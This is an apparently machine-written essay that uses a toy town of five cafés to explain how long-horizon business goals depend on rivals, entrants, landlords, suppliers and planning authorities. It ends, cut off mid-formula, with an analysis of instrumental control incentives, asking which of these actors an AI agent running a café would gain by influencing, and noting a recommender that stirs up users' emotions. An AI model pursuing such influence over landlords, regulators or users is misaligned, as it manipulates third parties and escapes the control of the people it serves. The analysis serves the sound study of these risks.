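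No single rate from these studies for how fast unusual profits fade would be safe to use for Café A. The samples include only companies with decades of accounts, which excludes most cafés and any firm that failed early. Still, the studies make it hard to believe that competition reliably removes unusual profits within three years, or even thirty.

Market shares can persist even longer. Ellison's slides describe research by Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé on 40 consumer brands, half of which had entered the market more than about a century earlier. The average share was 22%, but a brand's share was still 18 percentage points higher in the cities closest to where it started than in the most distant ones. Habit explains part of this gap, but probably not most of it. In a related study, people who moved to another state immediately shifted their purchases 60% of the way to the local pattern, which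 suggests that shelf space and advertising also matter. An established café with loyal customers may therefore keep part of its lead after rivals match its coffee and prices.

### Whether free entry makes the other actors irrelevant

Free entry can also be used to argue against the idea that a distant goal depends on more actors than a near one. If newcomers always arrive until economic profit is gone, Café A's economic profit in three years will be about zero whatever A does. This is easier to predict than A's profit over the next three days, because it doesn't require knowing who the actors are, while the three-day forecast requires the prices that B and E have posted.

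In some markets this is right. An Uber driver can make a sensible guess about the long-run effect of a fare increase on hourly earnings without knowing anything about any other driver. If plenty of people are always ready to enter, some almost certainly will, and a target well above normal profit is out of reach. No group of rivals could then plausibly change the chance of success by much, so such a goal has a small footprint, even with a distant evaluation date.

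But the forecast of zero profit is also a forecast of what entrants will choose. In the town of 1,440 customers, each of the five cafés earns $176 a day if nobody opens a sixth, and nothing if somebody does. A small town may have only two or three people with the money and interest to open a café, and all of them might easily decide against it. A's profit then depends on their decisions, even if A doesn't know who they are.

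The effect of entry can also depend on who enters. Bresnahan and Reiss found that new-car dealers did not fit the pattern in the other trades they studied, because a town had to be much larger to support a fourth dealer than one would expect from the figures for the third. They point out that the fourth was typically a second General Motors dealer, and so the first to compete with another dealer selling the same brand. Similarly, café A on the ring loses much more when a neighbour copies its method than when a distant café does.

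Even modest barriers to entry weaken the zero-profit result further. The free-entry formula assumes that the existing cafés move to make room for a newcomer. If they stay where they are, a sixth café has to open halfway between two of them, and it will not break even until the town has about 2,500 customers, compared with 1,440 under the formula. By then, each of the original five would be earning almost $600 a day.

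Economies of scale have a similar effect. If cafés came to need equipment that raised each one's fixed costs from $400 to $900 a day, 1,000 customers could support only three cafés. Each would earn $211 a day, and if a fourth opened, all four would lose money. Growth in the market does not necessarily make room for many more firms, because firms may respond by spending more. *Market entry* (Schrimpf, 2024) sets out a model, based on work by the economist John Sutton, in which firms compete for customers by advertising. In the model, *e* measures how strongly a firm's share responds to its advertising. If *e* is more than 1 and no more than 2, the number of firms approaches *e*/(*e* − 1) as the market grows. If *e* is 1.25, the market has room for at most five firms, however many customers there are.

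Network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it, can protect a firm even when rivals match its price. When more Uber drivers are waiting for passengers, the nearest free car is closer, so passengers wait less. A new ride-hailing app with the same fares but few drivers would have longer waits and struggle to attract passengers, and without passengers, drivers would have little reason to join. Competition among drivers can therefore remove their extra earnings within two months, while Uber, which sets the fares, faces a much weaker threat of entry.

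## Tracing suppliers, wages and the wider economy

So far the cafés have changed their prices, copied one another, opened and closed, while rents, wages and the price of coffee beans have stayed the same. Economists call this partial equilibrium analysis, because it lets one market adjust and holds the others fixed. General equilibrium analysis lets every market adjust. If the cafés hire more staff, wages in the town may rise. The bakery then has to pay its workers more, so it charges the cafés more for pastries. Workers with more money also buy more coffee, so the cafés hire again. A general equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply and demand balance in all these markets at once.

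This chain has no natural end. Marshall pointed out in a note that a perfect long period would give the factors of production time to adjust, then the factors that produce those factors, and so on. For the cafés, that means shop premises, then the builders who put them up, then the brickworks and the colleges that train bricklayers. He argued that, taken to its conclusion, the idea requires a stationary economy whose members could anticipate needs indefinitely far ahead. He thought that popular versions of David Ricardo's theory of value rested on this unstated assumption, which made them attractively simple and often misleading in practice. Anyone tracing a business goal therefore has to stop somewhere, at a point set by the evaluation date and the cut-off for a noticeable difference.

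### Landlords and the planning authority

When the town grew to 1,440 customers, each of its five cafés earned an economic profit of $176 a day until a sixth opened. Suppose instead that the local planning authority allows cafés on only five sites. A sixth café then can't open and compete this profit away, but people can still compete for the sites. If several people could run a café equally well, each would pay up to $176 a day more than the present rent, because she would still earn as much as she could elsewhere. When Café A's lease comes up for renewal, the landlord can raise the rent by the full $176, which returns A's economic profit to zero.

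Coffee still costs $4, because rent does not vary with the number of cups a café sells and so doesn't change the most profitable price. The rent is high because cafés are profitable, not the other way round. Marshall made a similar point about machinery and skills that producers cannot add to quickly. The income from these "has something of the nature of a rent", because it is a surplus over running costs and does not directly affect the price. A café owner who has bought her building makes zero economic profit, like one who rents, because she could let it to someone else for $176 a day more than before. Her accounting profit is still $176 a day higher than before the town grew.

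Café A earns $176 a day only while two parties outside the coffee trade don't change their decisions: the planning authority must keep its limit on sites, and the landlord must not raise the rent. If the authority permitted a sixth site and the cafés spaced themselves out evenly, each would only break even at the old rent. If A's lease has a year to run, A averages about $59 a day over three years, which is enough for a $50 target but not for a $150 one. A market-share goal also depends on the authority, because a sixth café would take some of A's sales, but it wouldn't be affected if landlords raised all five rents equally.

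Competition between tenants gives the landlord the value of the site, but not the value of anything that only A can do there. Suppose A alone knows the method that cuts the cost of a cup from $2 to $1. Once prices have settled, A earns about $444 a day in the larger town. Another tenant, using the old method, would offer at most $176 a day in extra rent, so A can match that offer and keep $268.

| A's daily profit | Old rent | Tenants bid up the rent |
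|---|---|---|
| Only A knows the cheaper method | $444 | $268 |
| All five cafés know it | $176 | $0 |

Imitators and landlords can therefore together remove a profit that neither could remove alone. However, the $176 is an upper limit on the rent increase. An empty shop earns its landlord nothing, so if few people want to open a café, A can bargain for part of the gain.

### Costs that every café shares

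A rise in wages or bean prices affects all five cafés at once, so it is easier to pass on to customers than a rise in one café's own costs. Suppose each cup costs 10 cents more to make. At 288 cups a day, A loses $28.80, and its profit falls from $176 to $147, below a $150 target, until the cafés reprint their menus. The price on the ring of five cafés settles $2 above the cost of making a cup, so it then rises to $4.10 and A earns $176 again. Bean growers can therefore matter more to a profit goal judged before the next price review than to one judged years later.

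That recovery depends on everyone buying a cup a day at any price. If the increase led a tenth of customers to make their coffee at home, A would sell 259 cups and earn $118. A would also recover less if its costs rose and its rivals' did not. While its neighbours hold their prices, A's best price rises by only 5 cents for every 10 cents of extra cost.

Higher wages can also bring in customers, since the town's workers buy its coffee. It is hard to guess from the coffee market alone whether the cafés gain or lose overall, and evidence from other markets shows that such guesses can be very wrong.

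### When wages and spending respond

In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber modelled the American economy of the mid-1980s, including people's decisions about whether to go to college. They simulated a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, funded by a tax. With wages held fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, it rose by only 0.46%, because the extra graduates reduced the pay advantage of having a degree, which offset most of the subsidy's effect.

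Both figures describe the long run. The initial change in enrolment depends on the wages students expect. Few extra students enrol even in the early years if they foresee the fall in graduates' relative pay, but the initial increase is much closer to 5.3% if they expect today's wages to last. A college with an enrolment target for next autumn would therefore need to know whether its applicants anticipate changes in pay. These results come from a simulation, not an actual subsidy, but Heckman and colleagues found the same large gap under several alternative assumptions.

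In the tuition model, subsidies also affect people who don't change their behaviour. With a much larger subsidy of $5,000, those who would have gone to college anyway earn less and pay more tax, but the subsidy leaves them slightly better off. Those who never go to college also pay more tax, but their wages rise because workers without degrees become scarcer.

Wider effects can also be larger than narrow ones. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) measured wider effects in rural western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The study covered 653 villages from mid-2014 to early 2017. The researchers chose at random which villages received money. They also varied the share of villages that received it in each area, from one third to two thirds, so that they could measure the effects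 on neighbouring villages. In the 12 months when payments peaked, the money equalled about 16% of the treated areas' annual output.

Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more, roughly the same increase as among the recipients. Most of the extra money came from wages. Recipients spent their money at local shops and mills, which then paid out more in wages. The other households had not run down their savings, and recipients had given away little of their money. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. One of the five researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, but because the villages were chosen at random, anyone's preferences are unlikely to have produced the main results.

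Businesses' revenue rose by 65% in the villages that received money and by 48% in those that did not. A simple comparison shows no reliable difference between them, but it misses the transfers' effects across village boundaries. A shopkeeper's 18-month sales target depended on what people in other villages did with their money, even if nobody in her own village had received a transfer. A profit target would have depended on it less, because profits rose too little for the researchers to rule out chance, and profit margins fell.

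The extra spending raised prices by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when payments were at their highest. One likely reason is that many businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business served 1.9 customers an hour, and a miller who waits for people to bring grain can serve more of them without working longer hours. Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, found that Kenyan firms use less of their capacity when they are small, or when they are in places with less economic activity or poorer access to markets. In a town whose cafés already have queues, the same spending would probably raise prices and wages more.

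Some responses took much longer than 18 months. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) followed up five to seven years after the transfers. Its preliminary results, which include effects from nearby villages, show that the money had raised migration into the villages by 27% and village population by 23%. It found no reliable change in the number of businesses. The newcomers could be customers, employees or competitors of a local shop, so a seven-year goal for the shop would depend on people who moved there after the owner set it.

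### When a supplier or customer fails

Distant businesses can affect a firm quickly. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) examines the March 2011 earthquake in north-east Japan and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. The study used a credit-reporting agency's records on about 750,000 firms, including their suppliers and customers, to compare firms by the number of business links between them and the disaster area. Firms at least five links away were the comparison group, and the study excluded every firm based in the four prefectures.

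Over the following year, firms with a supplier in the disaster area grew 3.8 percentage points more slowly than the comparison group, and firms with a customer there grew 3.1 points more slowly. The effect was smaller for firms further along the supply chain. Customers of the firms with a supplier in the area grew 2.8 points more slowly, and firms four links down the chain grew 2.1 points more slowly. Among indirect suppliers four links up the chain, the gap was 1.0 point.

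Power cuts could have produced a similar pattern, because firms near the disaster area were more likely both to lose electricity and to trade with firms inside it. Western Japan kept its supply because its grid runs at a different frequency from the eastern grid and little power can pass between the two. Carvalho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at western firms. When they replaced the actual business links with random ones, the pattern almost vanished.

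The researchers estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. In the same model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points if firms inside the disaster area had no links to firms outside it. Much of the disruption was brief, however. Japan's industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011, but had returned to its earlier growth rate a year after the earthquake. A supplier's supplier could therefore strongly affect whether a business meets a one-year goal but hardly affect its average results over ten years. A longer period gives the business time to replace that supplier, but also gives more suppliers time to fail.

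### Small firms and crowds of small firms

General equilibrium matters to a café owner even if her business is too small to move the market for beans, labour or buildings. Coffee growers belong to the footprint of her goal because they can raise her costs. Her size affects only whether she can influence them in turn. Marshall likewise observed that a firm which enlarges its premises adds so little to the whole trade's output that it barely lowers the price.

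The answer depends on her share of the market in question. It also depends on elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity caused by a 1% change in price. If a buyer increases its purchases, the price rises by roughly

price change = share of purchases × increase in purchases / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

where both elasticities count as positive numbers. Suppose Café A employs five of the 500 people who work in the town's kitchens and shops, and hires a sixth. A's share is 1% and its increase is 20%, so the demand for such workers rises by 0.2%. If each elasticity is 0.5, the wage also rises by 0.2%, which A can safely ignore. But if every employer in the town expands its staff by a fifth, demand rises by 20% and the wage by roughly 20%. No employer is any larger than before, and each could truthfully say that its own hiring made almost no difference.

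The effect of a sum of money also depends on the size of the market it enters. The Kenyan transfers came to less than 0.1% of the country's output in 2015, so they could hardly have moved national prices or wages. But in the villages that received them, they were large enough to change the income of people who had no connection with the charity.

When many people make the same decision, they can cancel out one another's gains. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, modelled a GiveDirectly experiment in Malawi whose results are not yet in. After the transfers, households in the model spend more time running shops and other small businesses, because a business that is open for longer gets more customers. This works for any one household, but the total number of customers depends on how much people want to buy, and the existing businesses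 already had enough idle time to serve them. The extra hours therefore produce no extra goods, while the households' farms produce less. In the model, time spent on these businesses rises by 13% in the first month, and the effect is almost gone after a year.

Kim and VanVuren doubt that households would switch so quickly. When they rule out switching, their estimate of the extra output from each dollar transferred rises from about $1.10 to $1.50. For Kenya, the estimate rises from $1.60 to $2.50, and the estimate without switching is closer to the result of the experiment there. Households that react more slowly may therefore do better as a group.

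The five cafés could have the same problem. Suppose opening an hour earlier costs A $20 a day and draws 30 customers from its neighbours. At a margin of $2 a cup, A gains $40 a day after that cost. If all five open earlier, none gains customers and each is $20 a day worse off. Copies of a single AI agent running many businesses would have the same problem, since they would tend to respond to the same news in the same way. A forecast that treats wages as fixed could then be wrong when all the copies act on it, even if it would be accurate for any one copy acting alone.

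A small business can also matter a lot to its direct partners. A local baker who sells a fifth of her pastries to Café A will notice when A cancels its order, even though the price of pastries stays the same. The Japanese suppliers whose sales growth fell when their customers were hit depended on particular firms in this way. The average firm in those records had fewer than six customers.

### How much prices reveal

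Prices might seem to make this tracing unnecessary. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind could gather the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among all the people who take part, but that prices let them act on it anyway. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Tin users don't need to know which, because the higher price is enough to make them use less. As some of them turn to substitutes, the change spreads to the markets for those substitutes and for everything made from them. Tens of thousands of people respond sensibly, although hardly any of them know the cause.

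A café owner who plans around the wholesale price of beans benefits in the same way. The price greatly reduces what she has to know to make today's decision, but her profit still depends on just as many people. Hayek wrote that there is "hardly anything that happens anywhere in the world" that might not affect the right decision, but that the person deciding need not know about these events as such.

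Even that claim is weaker for a goal that will be evaluated years from now. The reason tin is scarce does not matter for this week's order, but it may matter a great deal for a three-year plan, because a flooded mine can reopen within months while a new industrial use may last for decades. Two causes can produce the same price today and very different prices later, so a planner has to ask about the cause.

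The economist Kenneth Arrow saw this as a general difficulty with relying on prices. A price for goods delivered in three years would help, but most goods have no such price. Arrow (2013), in *Knowledge, Belief and the Economic System*, describes a firm that is building a steelworks and would like to sell its steel now for delivery in five years, but cannot because no such market exists. He explains that buyers and sellers of manufactured goods cannot agree on the details of something that innovation may change before delivery. Such markets do exist for some crops and minerals, which change little, but they do not extend very far into the future.

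Without these markets, each firm has to predict future prices. In *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System*, Arrow (1986) called this "an informational burden of an entirely different magnitude" from choosing well at known prices. Part of the burden comes from other people's plans, which also depend on forecasts. The rent that A's landlord demands next year depends on what she thinks a new tenant would pay. That depends on what the tenant thinks coffee will sell for and whether he expects the authority to permit a sixth site. Arrow credits the economist Oskar Morgenstern with observing that this leads to forecasts of forecasts, with no obvious place to stop.

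A business can avoid some of this dependence by fixing prices in advance. If Café A signs a three-year lease at today's rent, its landlord can no longer take the $176 before the evaluation date. A long-term order for beans at a fixed price gives similar protection against a poor harvest. Such contracts remove suppliers and landlords from the goal's footprint, provided that they honor the contracts and stay in business. Similar contracts are much harder to arrange for planning decisions or rivals' inventions.

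## Estimating the size and speed of long-run responses

For actors whom no contract ties down, whoever sets the goal has to estimate how strongly they will have responded by the evaluation date.

### Why responses tend to grow

A decision-maker who can adjust more things usually responds more strongly to a lasting change. This is the Le Chatelier principle, which Paul Samuelson brought into economics from chemistry.

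Suppose wages in the town fall by $1 an hour. The baker who supplies the cafés hires until another hour of work would bring in no more than it costs. With her present oven, each hour she adds to the working day lowers the value of the next by 50 cents, so she adds two hours.

Later she can also change the oven. Each extra hour of work makes another square foot of oven space worth 50 cents a day more, while each square foot she adds makes the next one worth $1 less. With two extra hours of work, she therefore adds one square foot. The larger oven makes labour more valuable, so she adds another hour, and then another half a square foot. Each round is half the size of the one before. In total she adds two square feet and four hours, which is twice the two hours she added in the short run.

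For the general case, let *a* be the amount by which each extra hour lowers the value of the next hour, and *b* the same for a unit of equipment. Let *c* be the amount by which a unit of equipment raises the value of an hour, which is also the amount by which an hour raises the value of a unit of equipment. If the wage falls by $1, the baker adds *L* hours and *K* units of equipment until

*aL* − *cK* = 1 and *bK* − *cL* = 0

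In the short run *K* is zero, so *L* = 1/*a*. In the long run *K* = *cL*/*b*, which gives

*L* = 1/(*a* − *c*²/*b*)

The denominator is smaller than *a*, so the long-run response is larger than the short-run one, except when *c* is zero and the two responses are equal. The denominator must also be positive, or the baker would never stop expanding. Because *c* is squared, the result is the same if equipment replaces labour instead of helping it. In that case the baker gives up some equipment, which also makes labour more valuable.

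This calculation applies to small changes. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extends the result to large changes for a firm whose two inputs are either complements at every scale or substitutes at every scale. The principle can fail when neither is true.

Suppose a batch of pastries brings in $38 after ingredients. It takes two hours of paid work by hand, or one hour with a machine that costs $16 a day to rent. At $15 an hour, the batch costs $30 by hand and $31 with the machine, so the baker doesn't rent the machine. If the wage rises to $20, the batch costs $40 by hand and she stops making it. Once she can rent the machine, the batch costs $36 and she starts again. The hours she pays for fall from two to zero, then rise to one, so the long-run response is smaller than the short-run one. The machine is useful with one hour of labour, but not with none or with two. *The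 Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996) concludes that the principle cannot hold for every large change, but that under weak conditions it holds on average.

Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, allow every part of a decision to change in the short run, at a cost. Apart from ties, the short-run choice lies between the old choice and the new long-run one if three conditions hold:

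- The change favours higher choices, so any increase that was worth making before it is still worth making afterwards.
- The parts of the decision reinforce one another. Two inputs that replace each other also qualify, because more of one goes with less of the other.
- Moving further from the starting point never costs less.

The last condition fails when adjustments have a minimum size. A café might want to add two tables, but its builder might refuse any extension for fewer than three. If three extra tables are better than none, the café overshoots by adding three, then removes one when it can.

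These conditions determine the direction of the adjustment but not its speed, which depends on how quickly costs rise with the size of each step. Dekel and colleagues also show that, under stronger assumptions, successive decision-makers who each consider only their own period adjust no faster than one who plans ahead, and may be slower. A café that changes managers every year, and holds each responsible only for that year's profit, might therefore take longer to invest than one run by its owner.

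So far only one firm has adjusted. Alexandrov and Bedre-Defolie (2017), in *LeChatelier-Samuelson principle in games and pass-through of shocks*, extend the principle to markets where players want to raise their choices when another player raises its own. The cafés on the ring set their prices this way. When Café A's costs fell, it cut its price by 50 cents while its rivals' prices were fixed, and by a total of 58 cents once every café had repriced.

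But its profit fell from $225 to $186 over the same period. The principle concerns how much people change their decisions. A larger response by others can wipe out the gain from one's own response, as happened to Uber drivers after a fare increase.

The principle implies that a rival or supplier who responds to a lasting change will probably respond more later, but it implies nothing about the number of actors. Showing that a three-year goal depends on more actors than a three-day one requires a separate argument about who else can act in time and whether their effects last.

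### Elasticities at different horizons

Illinois let local communities vote to choose a new electricity supplier for their residents, and switching lowered prices for years. In *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020) compared each of more than 250 communities that switched with five that had not but had similar patterns of electricity use in 2008 and 2009. The format of residents' bills stayed the same, so it could not explain any difference in use.

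The elasticity was −0.09 in the first six months and −0.27 after 25 to 30 months. A 10% price cut would raise use by about 0.9% at first and 2.7% two years later. Prices kept changing during the study, so these figures mix responses to older and newer changes. A model that separates them gives an elasticity of −0.08 in the first six months and −0.21 after 19 to 24 months, and forecasts −0.35 after about ten years. By these estimates, households make about 60% of their eventual adjustment within two years.

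International trade adjusts more slowly. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, used data on 183 economies from 1995 to 2018. Countries often change tariffs in response to changes in their imports, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. But members of the World Trade Organization must generally charge all other members the same tariff, so a small exporter can face a tariff change unrelated to its own sales. The researchers compared such exporters with countries whose trade agreements exempted them from the tariff change.

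| What changed | Early elasticity | Later elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity prices | −0.09 (first 6 months) | −0.27 (25 to 30 months) |
| Import tariffs | −0.76 (the year after the change) | About −2 (7 to 10 years) |
| Interest rates on loans | −1.1 (first year) | −2.9 (third year) |

The loan figures come from research by Karlan and Zinman. Deryugina and colleagues cite that research and also mention an appliance rebate programme whose effects were similar after one year and three years, so not every response grows over time.

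For an exporter with a three-year goal, the response will probably be somewhere between −0.76 and −2. The long-run figure of −2 is an average, and long-run elasticities range from −0.75 to −5 across broad groups of products. Boehm and colleagues' estimates also leave out any effect of the tariff on the exporting country's production costs or the importing country's overall demand, so the full response could be larger or smaller.

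Many goals, including Café A's, are averages over a whole period, so a slow response counts for less than its final size. Suppose it starts at once and completes half of what remains every *h* years. After *T* years, the completed share is

*s* = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)

and the average share over the period is 1 − *sh*/(*T* ln 2). With a half-life of one year, the response is 88% complete after three years, but its average over those years is only 58% of its final size.

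### What a firm's own tests miss

A firm can also measure responses itself by changing something for randomly chosen customers and comparing them with the rest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. The platforms' experiments typically last three days to three months, but the results the platforms care about take longer to appear.

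The participants agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Exceptions were more common in tests of content quality and prices. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, for instance, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Reversals may be more common than they seem, because companies run few long tests and tend to stop those with very bad early results.

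Even when a short test gets the direction of a response right, it can get the size badly wrong. For example, people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general, which a short test misses. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning on Google's search pages. For about three months, they showed one group of users a different selection of advertisements than a comparison group saw, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the first group had learned.

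That design gives no result until the end, so Hohnhold and colleagues added another comparison. Each day, they showed the experimental version to a fresh random group and compared its clicks with those of people who had been seeing that version all along. Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. On smartphones the long-term effects were strong, and Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers warn that short tests might have supported showing more advertisements to make more money.

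The music service Pandora ran a much longer test, from June 2014 to April 2016. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed almost 35 million listeners, whom Pandora had randomly assigned to groups that heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour on average. Playing 1% more advertisements reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end of the test. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three.

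How much that error matters depends on the goal. Adding one advertisement an hour, an increase of about 28%, eventually reduced listening by 2.1%. Pandora would then play about 25% more advertisements in total, compared with the 27% expected from an early test. A manager with a target for advertisements played could ignore that difference, but one with a target for listening hours would lose nearly four times as many hours as expected from the early test.

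Responses to the same change can also settle at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, found that listening took over a year to settle, while the number of paying subscribers settled in less than six months.

A longer test doesn't help, however, if the two groups compete with each other. Suppose the company that runs an ordering app used by all five cafés tests whether lower prices increase sales. It cuts Café A's price from $4 to $3.50 and leaves the other four unchanged. A's sales rise from 200 cups a day to 250, but all 50 extra cups come from B and E, which lose 25 each, so the other four cafés now average 187.5. The difference between A and the rest is 62.5 cups a day, which makes the price cut look successful. If the company then cuts all five prices, every café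 sells 200 cups a day, as before.

The app could avoid this error by changing every price in some towns and none in others, much as the ride-hailing study compared whole cities. But there are fewer towns than cafés, and some responses cross town boundaries. Google's tests have a similar limit. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment dividing users into groups cannot measure how advertisers or the owners of other websites react.

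### Predicting a late result from early ones

Few businesses can wait 21 months for each result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to predict a long-run result from several early measures. The analyst fits a formula that predicts the final outcome from the early measures, using older records that contain both, and then applies it to everyone in a new experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions estimates the long-run effect.

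Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate was also more precise than one from the full nine years of data, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The method needs more than random assignment, as *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. Under the key assumption, called surrogacy, the treatment affects the final outcome only in ways that the early measures capture. If *Y* is the final outcome, *S* the early measures and *X* what the analyst knew about each person beforehand, then

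E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, treated] = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, untreated]

where E means the average. A further assumption, comparability, is that the same early results lead to the same average outcome in the old records as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats both as requirements that the relationship between early and late results stays the same.

Rivals can break that relationship. Suppose Café A makes a cup for $1, charges $4 and earns $200 a day. It sends a random 100 of the town's 1,000 customers vouchers that lower its price to $3.50. Of these, 25 now buy from A instead of 20, and A earns $62.50 a day from the group instead of $60. B and E each lose two or three cups a day and don't notice. If the records of earlier vouchers show that such gains last, the index predicts that charging everybody $3.50 will earn A an extra $25 a day. But when A cuts the price for everybody,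 B and E lose 25 cups a day each and lower their own prices. A ends up earning $186 a day, which is $14 less than before the cut.

The prediction may have been good for the vouchers. A full launch is a different treatment, because it provokes a response from rivals that reduces A's later profit without affecting A's early sales. Running the voucher test for longer wouldn't reveal this. Even in Pandora's 21-month experiment, each group that heard an unusual number of advertisements contained only about 1% of listeners, so competing services had little reason to react. Adding rivals' prices to the early measures wouldn't help either, because those prices never moved during the tests. The effect on entrants is even harder to detect, since a few vouchers won't change anyone's decision to open a café, but years of lower prices might well deter someone.

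Records of full launches would be more useful, such as what happened in other towns after one café cut its price for everyone. The workshop participants likewise thought that an index works well only for experiments like the ones used to build it. One of them warned that an index can also stop working once people try to raise the early measure for its own sake. The same problem arises when someone writes an agent's objective.

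### Ranking the responses

With these limits in mind, a rough ranking takes four steps:

1. List the actors whose decisions could change the result, including those who are not doing anything yet.
2. Give each a response time, from today until its decision would affect the result. Leases and building work often set a minimum, and past changes that affected a whole market are the best guide to the rest.
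3. Cross out any actor whose response time runs past the evaluation date, unless someone faster is likely to act in anticipation, as airlines did before Southwest arrived.
4. For a goal that is an average, multiply each remaining effect by the share of the period during which it applies, and rank the results.

Suppose only Café A has the $1 method, its rivals have changed their prices, and Café A earns $186 a day against a target of $150. The response times below are invented.

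| Response | When it applies | Loss per day while it applies | Loss in three-month average | Loss in three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers add 10 cents to the cost of every café's cups | First month, until cafés reprint their menus | $24 | $8 | Under $1 |
| One neighbour copies the method | After one year | $74 | None | $49 |
| One far café copies the method | After one year | $25 | None | $17 |
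| The landlord raises the rent | After one year | $18 | None | $12 |
| The planning authority permits a sixth café | After four years | Not needed | None | None |

The suppliers have the largest dollar effect over three months but the smallest of the remaining actors over three years. Over that longer period, only a neighbour could make A miss its target alone. But a goal's footprint depends on the chance of success, not on dollars, so the smaller effects also need checking in combination. If both far cafés copied the method after a year, A would average $153 a day over the three years. The landlord's $12 effect would then take it below $150.

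## Which actors an AI agent would have reason to influence

An AI agent running Café A could treat the actors in that ranking as facts to plan around, like the weather, or it could try to change what they do. People who worry about giving agents distant goals expect the second, and their argument has three steps:

1. The result depends on more actors as the evaluation date moves out.
2. An agent that plans for the result gains by changing what those actors do, wherever it can.
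3. A later date therefore gives the agent reasons to influence more of them.

The town example supports the first step, with exceptions, because brief shocks have less effect on an average and free entry can mean that no single group determines the outcome. The second step depends on the words "wherever it can" and on what the agent would have to give up to gain influence.

### Dependence and control in a diagram

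*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to give a precise way to separate what an agent depends on from what it has an incentive to control. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision (*D*), a node for what it is trying to maximise (*U*, for utility), and nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Arrows never form a loop, so this month's price and next month's price need separate nodes.

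A variable *X* has value of control if the agent could do better by setting *X* itself. Roughly, this is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from *X* to *U*. But the agent may be unable to set *X*. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an earlier paper on the same approach, argues that an incentive should help predict behaviour, so an incentive to control something should exist only where the agent can affect it.

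Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive. Let *X_d* be the value that *X* would take if the agent chose *d*. The agent has the incentive if, for some *d* and whichever of its best plans it follows,

E[*U* when *X* = *X_d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where both averages take account of what the agent has observed, and everything except *X* responds to the agent's actual decision. Suppose Café A considers putting up a sign that promises to match any price. Imagine that the neighbouring cafés see the sign but customers don't. If A's expected profit would still change, A has an instrumental control incentive on its neighbours' prices. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from *D* through *X* to *U*.

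For Café A, let *D* be the agent's whole plan for prices and spending, and let *U* be profit up to the evaluation date. When that date is three days away, one arrow runs from the plan to customers' purchases and another from purchases to profit. An arrow also runs to purchases from the prices at the neighbouring cafés, B and E. No arrow runs from A's plan to those prices, because all the cafés review their prices monthly. The rent and the price of beans each have an arrow to profit, but the plan has no arrow to either of them.

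At three years, more arrows lead from the plan to B's and E's later prices, a possible newcomer's decision, the landlord's demand when the lease ends, and the planning authority's decision about a sixth site. All of these lead to profit. The far cafés, C and D, are now on a longer chain that passes through B and E.

| Actor | Three days | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Control incentive | Control incentive |
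| Neighbours B and E | Value of control only | Control incentive |
| Far cafés C and D | Neither | Control incentive |
| Landlord | Value of control only | Control incentive |
| Possible newcomer | Neither | Control incentive |
| Planning authority | Neither | Control incentive |
| Bean growers | Value of control only | Value of control only |

A is a price taker in the market for beans, so no arrow runs from its plan to the growers at either date.

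The table shows only where an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships. An incentive to control something can be harmless, as when a café influences its customers by making good coffee, but the diagram doesn't distinguish this from less welcome methods. In the paper's main example, a system that recommends posts may stir up its users' emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

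### When influence pays

Influence usually costs money now and brings a return later, if it works. Suppose it costs *K*, succeeds with probability *q*, and raises daily profit by *g* after a delay of *L* days. For a goal of maximising total profit over *T* days, it pays if

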